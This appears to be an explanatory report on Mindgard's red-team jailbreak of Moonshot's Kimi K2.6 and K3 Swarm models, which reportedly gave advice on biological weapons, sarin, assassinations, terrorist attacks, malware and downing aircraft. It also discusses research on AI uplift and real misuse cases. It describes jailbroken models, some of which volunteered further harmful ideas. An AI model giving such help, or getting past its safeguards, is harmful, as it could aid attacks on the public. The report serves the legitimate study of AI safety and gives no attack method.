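# What Peter Garraghan ("Peter Garrigan" on Fox News) said Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced under manipulation

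## What was reported about Kimi, and by whom?

The Beijing company Moonshot AI develops Kimi, a family of large language models (the type of AI system behind chatbots). In July 2026 Mindgard, a British firm that tests the security of AI systems, manipulated two versions of Kimi into giving advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (bdnews24.com News Service, 2026) reports that Mindgard published its findings in a blog post on 12 September. The BBC reported them at the end of that month, and Fox News followed on 1 October. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, a computer science professor at Lancaster University, described the findings to the press. Fox spelled his name "Garrigan".

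Gillian Turner, Fox's senior foreign policy correspondent, presented the story on the programme *Special Report*. The accompanying article, Fox News' *Chinese AI model investigated after researcher says it provided instructions for bioweapons* (2026), has six paragraphs and fewer than 200 words in the copy that WFMD (2026), a radio station in Frederick, Maryland, posted under the same headline. Turner reported that Moonshot had opened an internal investigation after a researcher found that one of its models would, under manipulation, give instructions for developing biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. The researcher told Fox that it would also give instructions for planning terrorist attacks with real-time data, creating sarin, developing malware and taking down aircraft. He called the findings "quite damaging and worrying". He said that he had seen these problems in American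 models too, and that "it's a fundamental flaw in the technology".

The word "investigated" in the headline could mislead readers into thinking that a regulator or the police were involved, but the only investigation Turner reported was Moonshot's own. The article could also mislead by linking the findings to worries about AI models that conceal their capabilities. The researcher described a person getting a model to do what its developer had tried to prevent, and he told Fox nothing about concealment.

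The article provides little evidence. It omits Kimi's version number, how many requests the researcher tried, how many succeeded, and any mention of Mindgard. It also omits samples of the output, which is sensible given the subject, but readers therefore have only the researcher's word for how serious the answers were.

*Safeguards* are everything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are part of the model itself, because its developer has trained it to decline certain requests. Others are added around it, such as filters that screen what users type and what the model writes back, or checks on who holds an account. A *jailbreak* is input written to make a model ignore its safeguards, which is what Fox meant by "manipulated". A jailbreak is needed only when there is a safeguard to get past. If a model provides dangerous material at the first plain request, it has no working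 safeguard against that request.

Mindgard was *red-teaming* Kimi, which means testing it by attacking it to find and report its weaknesses. Neither Fox nor bdnews24.com reported that anyone outside the firm had obtained such answers from Kimi, or that anyone had acted on them.

### Peter Garraghan and Mindgard

The Fox article does not connect "Peter Garrigan" with Lancaster or Mindgard, so identifying him as Peter Garraghan is an inference from matching details, though a safe one. The day before Fox's report, bdnews24.com summarised a BBC story in which Garraghan described the same kind of failure in models from the same company. Both accounts list biological weapons and assassinations first among the harms, and in both, Moonshot was reviewing the matter internally and was in contact with the people who had raised it. If Garrigan and Garraghan were different people, two researchers with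 nearly the same name would have had to reach the same result about the same product and go to the press in the same week. The two names also sound similar, and confusing them would be an easy mistake in broadcasting.

Lancaster University's profile page, *Professor Peter Garraghan*, lists him as Professor in Distributed Systems (the study of computers working together as one), with more than 80 research articles and a role advising the UK government on AI security and safety. The university's page for his laboratory, *SEAL Lab team*, gives his title as Chair Professor in Computer Science, which explains why news reports differ on what he is a professor of. He researches attacks on AI systems and defences against them, so he is well qualified to judge whether a safeguard failed. That expertise does not make him an authority on whether instructions for a biological weapon would work, and his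 profile lists no research in biology or chemistry.

Garraghan is also the founder and Chief Science Officer of Mindgard, which sells organisations the means to find and fix weaknesses in their AI systems, according to the company's *Offensive Security for AI Systems & Agents*. James Brear is its chief executive. The company says it has publicly disclosed more than 150 AI vulnerabilities and that what it learns from them strengthens its product. Publishing a failure in a famous model is therefore both research and advertising for Mindgard. The company grew out of Lancaster University and has outside investors. The university's *Lancaster spinout Mindgard raises $8M to revolutionise AI security* announced an $8 million funding round.

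Garraghan leads the Lancaster University laboratory and founded Mindgard, and two of the laboratory's PhD students hold founding engineering posts at the company, according to their university biographies. The university connection is therefore not an independent check on the company.

Mindgard's commercial interest is a reason for caution about how typical and how grave the failures were, more than about whether they happened. A security firm has a reason to pick the most alarming outputs, publish them prominently and say less about the attempts that failed. It has much less reason to invent results, because Moonshot can examine the same models and contradict it, and a reputation for false reports would badly damage its business. According to bdnews24.com, Moonshot responded that it welcomed outside scrutiny and that its models had refused such requests at a high rate in its own tests. That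 response concerns how often Kimi fails and does not dispute Mindgard's particular examples.

Moonshot has money at stake too, and far more of it, which gives it a strong incentive to present a safety failure as rare. Gordon (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company raised $2 billion in May at a valuation of over $20 billion, that its backers include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, and that it was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong.

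### Which Kimi?

Fox referred only to "Kimi". The BBC, as summarized by bdnews24.com, reported that Mindgard's findings concern Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. At least one of Mindgard's warnings, that a compromised model could let hackers run code, was specifically about K2.6.

Moonshot released K2.6 on 20 April 2026 and its successor, Kimi K3, on 16 July, according to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi Agent*. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numerical values learned in training that determine how a model responds. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called it the largest open-source model in the world by that measure. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government bodies that evaluate AI models, focused on K3's ability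 in cyber operations.

Both K2.6 and K3 are *open-weight* models, meaning that anyone may download their trained parameters (the "weights"), run them and modify them. Most of the leading American models are closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's service or a partner's. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommended running K3 on clusters of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that AI systems use. That is data-centre equipment, but many companies and institutions own or rent it, and a copy on their hardware runs outside Moonshot's filters and account checks.

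Moonshot also calls K3 an *agentic* model in its model card, *Kimi K3*. An *agent* is a model that uses tools such as web search, code execution or accounts to carry out a task in steps. Moonshot says its own agent first breaks the user's request into subtasks and draws up a plan, then picks from more than 20 built-in tools, including a web browser and a command line for running programs. If a step goes wrong, the agent changes the plan and tries again without asking the user. At the end, it delivers a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a working website.

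"K3 Swarm" is Moonshot's label for its Agent Swarm feature running on K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. It is not a third model alongside K2.6 and K3. Moonshot introduced Agent Swarm in January 2026 with the earlier Kimi K2.5 and has since moved it to newer models. One main agent divides up the user's task and creates up to 300 sub-agents, which work on their parts at the same time. Each sub-agent keeps its own notes and passes only its main conclusions back to the main agent, which assembles the result. In Moonshot's example, a user asks for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, and the system sends out separate searchers for the niches and merges what they find into one table. A single task can involve more than 4,000 tool uses.

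For Agent Swarm, Moonshot trained only the main agent and left the sub-agents' abilities unchanged. It rewarded the main agent for good final results and, early on, for dividing the work properly. Users can find K3 Swarm in the model menu of the Kimi app or on Moonshot's website. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, only members on certain plans can use it.

K3 was not public before 16 July, and Mindgard first wrote to Moonshot on 27 July, the date by which Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights. So Mindgard almost certainly tested K3 Swarm as Moonshot offered it to members, with whatever filters it had around the model at the time, and not a downloaded copy that someone had altered. If so, the failure was in Moonshot's own service. Experts cited by bdnews24.com think the open weights raise the risk of misuse, but that is a separate concern, because Mindgard did not need the weights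 to get its result.

Mindgard reported jailbreaking K3 Swarm, which is K3 inside a larger system with a specially trained main agent. The same jailbreak might or might not work on K3 in an ordinary chat. "Kimi K3 gave instructions for biological weapons" is still a reasonable shorthand for what Mindgard reported.

Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported the 23 October launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further training. Moonshot planned to release its weights on 4 November. Mindgard's July tests predate this version. Further training can strengthen, weaken or barely change a model's safeguards, so the July results don't show how K3.1 Pro's safeguards compare with K3's.

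### How far to trust each account

Mindgard's 12 September post is the most direct account of the tests and the best source for what the firm found and when, but Mindgard is an interested party.

The next source, Chris Vallance's BBC report of 29 September, is better for some purposes. The BBC put the findings to Moonshot and got a reply. Mindgard says Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC approached Moonshot. The BBC also spoke to Alan Woodward, a University of Surrey professor who is outside the dispute. His comments, as reported by bdnews24.com, address regulation and prosecuting people who misuse AI, but not the quality of Kimi's answers. The bdnews24.com summary mentions no attempt by the BBC to repeat the tests.

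An interview with Garraghan in the Daily Mail ranks third. It can add detail in his own words, but he is describing the same tests.

For the central claim, the blog post, the BBC report, the interview and the Fox broadcast count as only one source, because they all rely on what Mindgard's staff saw on their screens in July. Copies such as the one on WFMD's site spread the claim without adding support. Independent support would have to come from a second team that tried the same thing, or from Moonshot, which can examine its own models and any records it kept of the sessions.

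The Fox report comes last because it is the shortest of the four and gets Garraghan's name wrong. It is still useful because it includes his remark about American models and says Moonshot was in direct contact with him by 1 October.

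## Which kinds of harmful content did Garraghan say Kimi produced?

According to press coverage, Garraghan said Kimi produced six kinds of harmful content: biological weapons, sarin, assassinations, terrorist attacks using real-time data, malware and attacks on aircraft. Only Fox is known to have reported all six. Fox paraphrased the list, so the labels may not be Garraghan's own. They don't amount to six separate failures because they overlap; a sarin attack on a crowd, for example, would also be a terrorist attack.

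Fox reported that Kimi gave "instructions" for biological weapons and assassinations, but used a weaker term, "information", for the other four categories. Information on sarin could mean anything from an encyclopedia entry to a recipe. Garraghan called the findings damaging, which suggests something worse than an encyclopedia entry, but Fox's wording doesn't make clear which it was.

The table shows which source reported each category of content. The BBC column is based on the summary by bdnews24.com. The Mindgard column is based on an article for HuffPost Korea by 유 (2026), *중국 AI 기업 문샷 '키미' 모델이 안전장치 풀고 생화학·핵무기 제조법 파악했다*, which describes Mindgard's blog post in some detail but is unreliable in places. A dash means that nothing confirms the source reported that category, though it may have.

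| Category | Fox | BBC | Daily Mail | Mindgard's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes, for K2.6 and K3 Swarm | – | Yes |
| Sarin | Yes | – | – | Not by name, but "biochemical weapons" |
| Assassinations | Yes | Yes, for K2.6 and K3 Swarm | – | Yes |
| Terrorist attacks using real-time data | Yes | – | One answer about the London Underground | – |
| Malware | Yes | – | – | Yes |
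| Attacks on aircraft | Yes | – | – | – |

Garraghan defended going public partly by pointing out that Mindgard had withheld key details of how it got past the safeguards, וולמן (2026) reported in *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת* for the Israeli site Ynet.

### Biological weapons

Biological weapons and assassinations are the two best-sourced categories, and the only two that the press links to particular models. According to bdnews24.com, both K2.6 and K3 Swarm gave "advice on making biological weapons". HuffPost Korea reports that Mindgard's tests took place on 20 July, four days after Moonshot launched K3.

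A biological weapon uses a disease-causing organism, or a poison made by a living thing, to hurt people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members, including China, Britain and the United States, from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. Members must also stop people on their territory from doing so. The treaty was written half a century before today's AI chatbots and sets no rules for what AI models may output.

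Developers therefore have their own reasons to train models to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, describes the danger as malicious people using AI systems they can legitimately access. Such a person needs only an ordinary account, so the model's refusal may be one of the few obstacles to getting an answer.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a broader argument from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. He argues that few people have both the wish and the skill to kill on a huge scale, but that a powerful model could supply the skill to someone who has only the wish, and could help existing experts do more damage. Against this, Transformer points out that nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack, and that informed people still disagree about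 how much to worry.

There is some evidence that people have tried to misuse models in this way. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* covered attempts that Anthropic said it had stopped on its own service. A harmful project can look like ordinary research, since scientists study dangerous organisms to make vaccines and treatments. Andy Weber, a former senior American defence official now at the Council on Strategic Risks, told the newspaper that only trusted researchers should have access to AI tools capable of such work. That would make restricted access the main safeguard and rely less on the model to screen each request.

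Fox, bdnews24.com and HuffPost Korea don't name any organism or toxin, and they don't print any of Kimi's answers. Readers therefore can't tell whether Kimi gave a general outline or something more specific, let alone whether the advice would have worked.

### Sarin

Fox is the only source that names sarin, and it did not say which Kimi model produced the information. HuffPost Korea's list of what Mindgard reported includes "biochemical weapons", a Korean term that covers both chemical and biological weapons. This partly supports the sarin claim, since sarin is a chemical weapon.

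Sarin is a nerve agent, a poison that disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members include China, Britain and the United States, bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Sarin is on the treaty's most tightly controlled list. Countries may keep only small amounts of the chemicals on that list, for purposes such as medical research and protection against attack.

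Groups other than governments are also a worry. In 1995 the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Although one attack can kill many people, sarin doesn't spread from person to person as an infection can, so the harm depends much more on how much an attacker makes and releases.

Developers can separate acceptable questions from dangerous ones more easily for chemical weapons than for biology. Doctors, historians and emergency planners have good reasons to ask what sarin does or how hospitals treat it, but hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a public chatbot how to make it. A well-designed safeguard would let Kimi answer the first kind of question and decline the second. Fox's phrase, "creating sarin gas", puts Garraghan's finding in the second group, but the article gives no details of Kimi's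 answer.

### Assassinations

The BBC and Fox both reported that Kimi helped with assassinations, and HuffPost Korea reported that Mindgard's post included the same category. Bdnews24.com attributes both this help and the help with biological weapons to K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Two other reports on these models also list both harms: *Kitajska umetna inteligenca dala navodila za izdelavo biološkega orožja* (2026), from Monitor in Slovenia, and 송's (2026) article for the South Korean site Wikitree, *중국 문샷AI 키미, 탈옥에 뚫려 생물무기·암살법 내놨다…오픈웨이트라 막기 더 어렵다*. These reports show only that the press described the category consistently.

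Assassination is targeted violence, meaning an attack on a chosen person. It harms fewer people than a biological or chemical weapon could, but it also takes less skill. Safeguards matter here because far more people could act on a plan to kill one person than could build a weapon of mass destruction, so even modest help might reach somebody able to use it. Developers also have to allow for novelists, historians and bodyguards, who ask about assassinations without meaning any harm.

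The press accounts of Kimi's answers mention no target and no method. Leaving these out protects any person involved, but it also hides whether the answers concerned a real person, the fact that would best show how serious they were. A general discussion of political murder is much less dangerous than a plan against someone who is alive and whose movements a model could look up.

### Terrorist attacks using real-time data

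Fox reported that Kimi could provide information on "planning terrorist attacks using real-time data", but did not say which Kimi model. The Daily Mail reported that one answer about terrorism concerned the London Underground.

Unlike the other categories, terrorism is defined by its purpose. It is violence, or the threat of it, meant to intimidate the public or a government for a political, religious or ideological cause, and it can involve almost any means. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, has listed 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*. Readers therefore can't learn much about what Kimi wrote from the phrase "terrorist attacks" alone. HuffPost Korea reports that Mindgard's findings included bomb-making, which could fall under terrorism,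 but it does not connect the bombs to real-time data or to any place.

The words "real-time data" make the claim more specific. A model has no information from after its training ends unless someone supplies it or the model can look it up. An answer that uses current information could fit conditions on a particular day, which a general manual could not. The phrase also suggests that Kimi was using a tool such as web search, though Fox did not say so.

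Developers train models to refuse help with planning attacks because an answer could combine facts that are harmless on their own. Passengers need train timetables, and no developer would want a model to withhold them, but a timetable becomes dangerous as part of a plan to kill passengers. A safeguard that looks only for forbidden facts would miss such a plan, so the model has to consider what the user intends to do.

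### Malware

Malware is software written to damage computers, steal from them or spy on their users. Fox reported that Kimi would provide information on developing it. HuffPost Korea's account of Mindgard's findings also attributes malware to "the Kimi models" in general. This category therefore has more support than sarin or aircraft, but neither outlet names the type of malware or prints any code.

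Someone with instructions for a physical weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to build it, whereas a working malicious program is ready to use and easy to copy. Developers have to balance this risk against the needs of legitimate security researchers, who study malware and sometimes write test versions to check their defences. UK AISI and CAISI assessed K3's cyber ability, which is separate from its willingness to write malware.

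The malware claim is about what Kimi will write for a user, which is a separate issue from Mindgard's warning about hackers running code through a compromised K2.6. According to bdnews24.com, that warning was about misuse of the computers on which Kimi runs and their internet connection. An attacker might combine the two, but evidence for one doesn't support the other.

### Attacks on aircraft

The claim about aircraft has the least support of the six. Its only basis is Fox's phrase "taking down aircraft", with no model named. Fox did not say whether this meant airliners, military planes or small drones, or whether the attack would be physical or electronic. Such attacks differ greatly in difficulty and in the number of lives at risk.

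If Garraghan meant passenger planes, hundreds of people could die suddenly. The Montreal Convention of 1971 requires its members to make destroying a civil aircraft in service a serious crime, and developers have the same reason to refuse help with it as with any other mass killing. Pilots, engineers and accident investigators need to discuss how aircraft fail, so a model that refused everything on the subject would be of little use to them. Fox published no technical detail about "taking down aircraft," so outsiders have almost nothing they can use to assess the claim.

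### Suggestions that nobody asked for

Garraghan also told the BBC that, once jailbroken, Kimi would "freely offer up recommendations about other topics that are also nefarious". He called it "inventive and creative" in doing so, according to bdnews24.com. So some of the harmful material apparently went beyond what the researchers had requested.

A user who makes a harmful request has already chosen the subject, but when a model volunteers a suggestion, its output introduces the subject. This difference matters most for a user who has a grievance but no clear plan. Such a person might not know what to ask and would get little direction from a model that only answered questions, but a model that proposed further kinds of harm could widen their aims.

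The claim is also relevant to how safeguards are tested. Testers usually give a model a list of harmful requests and count how many it declines. This count may miss harmful ideas that the model adds to an answer, because the list sets the topics in advance. Testers would have to read the whole conversation to find them.

Chatbots often end an ordinary answer by proposing a next step, such as offering a shopping list after a recipe. The most likely explanation is that Kimi kept doing this after the jailbreak, when the conversation was already about something harmful, so its behavior doesn't show that it wanted to cause harm. The safeguards would still have failed, because they should stop harmful help whether the user or the model raises the topic.

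Garraghan has not given enough detail in the press accounts to judge how serious the suggestions were. Naming another dangerous subject is a much smaller failure than supplying instructions for it. The reports also don't show how often Kimi made such suggestions, or whether any of the six categories first came up that way. Mindgard's list may therefore partly reflect topics Kimi suggested, rather than only those the researchers chose to test.

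### How the story changed in retelling

The largest addition is nuclear weapons. HuffPost Korea says the BBC reported that researchers had used Kimi to learn how to make them, and says they also appear in Mindgard's blog post. The attribution to the BBC is probably a mistake. Bdnews24.com and Ynet both drew on the BBC story, but bdnews24.com mentions only biological weapons and assassinations, and Ynet only biological weapons. Both outlets would probably have mentioned nuclear weapons, which would have been among the most alarming items in the story. Nuclear weapons are also missing from the list Garraghan gave Fox.

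The attribution to Mindgard is harder to judge. HuffPost Korea gives details from the post that the other reports lack, so its writer may have read the post and found nuclear weapons mentioned there. Nuclear weapons don't belong on the list of what Garraghan said Kimi produced until someone confirms that the post mentions them.

HuffPost Korea also opens by claiming that Kimi bypassed its safeguards of its own accord. The article later reports that Mindgard's researchers jailbroke the models, which agrees with bdnews24.com, Monitor and Wikitree. It also says Mindgard described the models as playing an active role in the process, which may be the source of the opening claim. But the researchers set up the test, so the models did not bypass their safeguards unprompted. Ynet makes a milder version of the same error when it says the models were able to bypass their developers' limits, although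 it also makes clear that researchers were behind the jailbreak.

Fox wrongly connected the findings with AI models "concealing capabilities". In the copy on WFMD's site, those words link to another Fox story, about fears that Chinese models are "sleeper agents" and a report that they wrote more vulnerable code for American users. Mindgard's tests, as reported, did not examine whether models conceal capabilities. To show that, researchers would need evidence that a model had hidden an ability or deliberately performed below its best. The rest of Fox's sentence, about models behaving in ways their developers did not intend, fits the findings well enough.

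Smaller changes also made the results sound more certain or more severe. Monitor wrote "detailed instructions" where bdnews24.com wrote "advice", and Ynet's headline said the models taught researchers to produce a biological weapon. HuffPost Korea wrote "Kimi K3" where other outlets specified K3 Swarm, the version that divides a task among many agents. Outlets also differed on what Garraghan said Kimi volunteered. In bdnews24.com's English quotation it recommends other "topics", while in Ynet's Hebrew it recommends further malicious actions, and in HuffPost Korea's Korean it also supplies ingenious methods. Translation may explain some of these differences, but supplying methods goes well beyond recommending topics.

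Ynet also reported that Moonshot had criticised Mindgard for making the weakness public. Bdnews24.com did not report this criticism, only Moonshot's statement that it welcomed outside scrutiny. Ynet may have kept a line from the BBC that bdnews24.com cut, or may have misread the company's reply.

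## Would the answers have helped anyone do harm?

Garraghan has called Kimi's answers "actionable", meaning that somebody could act on them. But Mindgard has not proven that the answers would work, according to Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026), a repost of the BBC's report. Both can be true, because instructions can be easy to follow and still fail when one step is wrong.

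It would have been illegal and dangerous for Mindgard to test the most serious answers by following them. The firm could have asked specialists to read them, but the BBC didn't mention such a review. Mindgard argued that the safeguards should have kept the models from discussing these subjects at all. That is a fair standard, since a developer can't rely on a model's mistakes to protect the public, and a later version may make fewer of them. But the models' failure to meet it doesn't show how much danger the July 2026 answers created.

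### What counts as uplift

*Uplift* is how much further a model gets someone towards a harmful goal than they could get without it. An alarming answer may provide very little uplift if the same material is easy to find elsewhere. An article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point also counts reaching the goal faster or more reliably as uplift. The same article says that "confident nonsense carries no uplift", however dangerous it looks to a reader who can't spot the errors.

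To judge Kimi's answers, one would have to know four things:

- whether Kimi answered the request
- whether the answer was correct
- whether it added anything to what a search engine would have found
- whether a novice could have acted on it

The only public evidence that Kimi answered is Mindgard's own account. Nobody has published evidence on whether those answers would have helped anyone do harm. The best substitute is research on other companies' models, most of it about biology.

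### Correct answers, and better ones than a search gives

Strong models can answer difficult biology questions correctly. According to Transformer, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists in 2025 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems. But someone who wants to make something harmful needs a long series of correct answers and has to know what to ask.

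*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only ordinary internet access, on tasks done entirely on a computer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it. Across all the tests, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI. This slightly overstates the change in accuracy, which rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

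This is good evidence that a model can help a novice more than a search engine does. But the novices started from a low level, and even with AI they got more than four-fifths of the material wrong. That would be a serious handicap in a procedure where every step has to work.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The research group Active Site ran the most informative trial of whether novices can turn a model's help into physical results (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The group recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

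Each participant had five tasks, which together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. They included handling liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use as a tool. The researchers gave safety training and stated the goal of each task, but not how to reach it. Participants also had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

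The trial used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. These are separate filters that check a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. The trial therefore resembles the use of a jailbroken model more closely than a test of the public versions would have, although the models may still have refused some requests because of their training.

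The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The other results favoured AI a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got that far.

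Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial does not prove that AI gives novices no help, because it could have missed a real and worrying effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Because so few people in either group completed them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

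It does show why good test scores may not lead to good laboratory work. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video teaches manual skills better than text.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But the models it tested are now old. Kimi K3 came out almost eleven months after the trial ended, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

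The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the board that authorised publication. The researchers registered their main measure before they began, which made it harder for anyone to choose a reassuring one afterwards.

### What experts made of other chatbots' answers

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about skilled people misusing a model than about novices. A trained biologist can ask better questions and catch mistakes that would stop a student, so we can learn little from a trial of beginners about how much a model would help skilled people.

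In April 2026, scientists gave New York Times reporters some evidence on this for *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. They shared more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots had discussed obtaining genetic material, making weapons from it and releasing them in public places.

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, described another conversation, with a chatbot that an AI company had hired him to test before its release. The chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen harder to treat and proposed a plan for an attack. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", he said. Garraghan similarly complained that Kimi volunteered harmful suggestions. Relman did not name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. He said the company added some safeguards after his test, but he found them insufficient.

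Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. In them, the chatbots discussed spreading a biological agent over a city, ranked threats to livestock and gave a recipe for a new toxin. A Google tool gave another scientist, who asked to remain anonymous, 8,000 words on making a virus that once caused a pandemic. He said the answer contained errors but could still have considerably helped someone with bad intentions.

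The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared building a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He doubted that an amateur could do it, but he too was concerned about experienced people.

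Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, who works on safety at Anthropic, said that producing plausible-sounding text is very different from giving people "what they'd need to act". Google added that its chats with Esvelt came from an earlier model and contained only public information.

The companies have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but their objection is reasonable and also applies to Kimi. It is strongest for novices and weaker for specialists who have the practical skill but need an idea or a plan, which is the sort of help Hanke and Kuhn described. The companies also said the information was public, but a model can still help by gathering scattered facts and putting them in order.

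Independent specialists read what the chatbots wrote in these conversations and gave their opinions under their own names, which has not happened publicly with Mindgard's conversations. The newspaper withheld the most dangerous parts.

### Attempts outside a test

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five real cases, not tests, in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. The company disrupted the activity covered in the report between December 2025 and August 2026.

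Anthropic did not assert that any of these scientists meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone in a case linked to a military institute intended to make a weapon. But Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who reviewed the report before publication, said it supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. In these cases, scientists hid who they were or what they were doing, but some of them may simply have wanted a product that Anthropic does not sell in their countries.

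Anthropic only partly blocked these attempts, though the press described them as blocked. Its classifier stopped the requests that led to the first investigation. In another case, the classifiers restricted a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged to have given limited help, mainly clerical work on data analysis and study design. But Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for a third project in about an hour, and two projects on toxins went ahead largely unhindered until Anthropic banned the accounts. The company had designed its classifier to keep novices from known weapons, but these users were specialists working on new compounds.

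In such cases, the model mostly helps scientists work faster. Doing in an hour what would otherwise take days or weeks is a real gain, though writing a grant application is far from building a weapon. Anthropic also found that one platform sent requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic did not name Kimi, but the finding suggests that some specialists value a model simply because it will answer.

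Anthropic wrote that tests had shown its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance for its current models. It launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. This is a reason to doubt that the modest results of 2025 still hold for the best models, but it doesn't establish how good Kimi is at biology.

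In another case, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of trying to make a poison for an Islamic State attack. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) reports that he had not managed to make the poison when police stopped him. OpenAI said that the information he sought was already online. A would-be attacker may well consult a chatbot, but that alone does not show that the chatbot helped him.

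### Why biology is a poor guide to the rest of the list

The obstacles to using an answer to do harm differ across Garraghan's other five categories, so the biology results, both reassuring and worrying, apply to some categories more than others.

Sarin is the closest case to biology, because an attacker would again need materials, equipment and practical skill. CTC Sentinel (2026), the West Point centre's journal, notes that Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and access to hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its attack on a crowded subway killed 13 people. The group wanted mass killing and did not achieve it even with that money and expertise, which suggests that written instructions alone would not be enough. But David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that Aum had also failed to work out how to release the sarin. A model that helped with planning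 might therefore add to the danger even if its chemistry were no better than a textbook's.

Malware is much easier to assess because a specialist can run it on an isolated computer and see what it does. Governments have already tested Kimi K3 on related skills, and their results are the closest thing to independent evidence about the model Mindgard jailbroke.

UK AISI and CAISI asked K3 to develop ways of exploiting 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 made some progress but never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, so a real one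 could be harder to attack.

The two institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting this work. Their tests provide evidence from outside Mindgard that K3 will help with cyberattacks, and they measure how well it can. They don't show whether the malware Garraghan described worked, or how much K3 would add to a novice's abilities.

Evidence from real use that AI helps people do harm is also stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. Anthropic reported that individuals using Claude had sustained attacks on many victims at once, which would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. Those people used a different model from Kimi K3, but they needed no laboratory skills, and their targets were already online.

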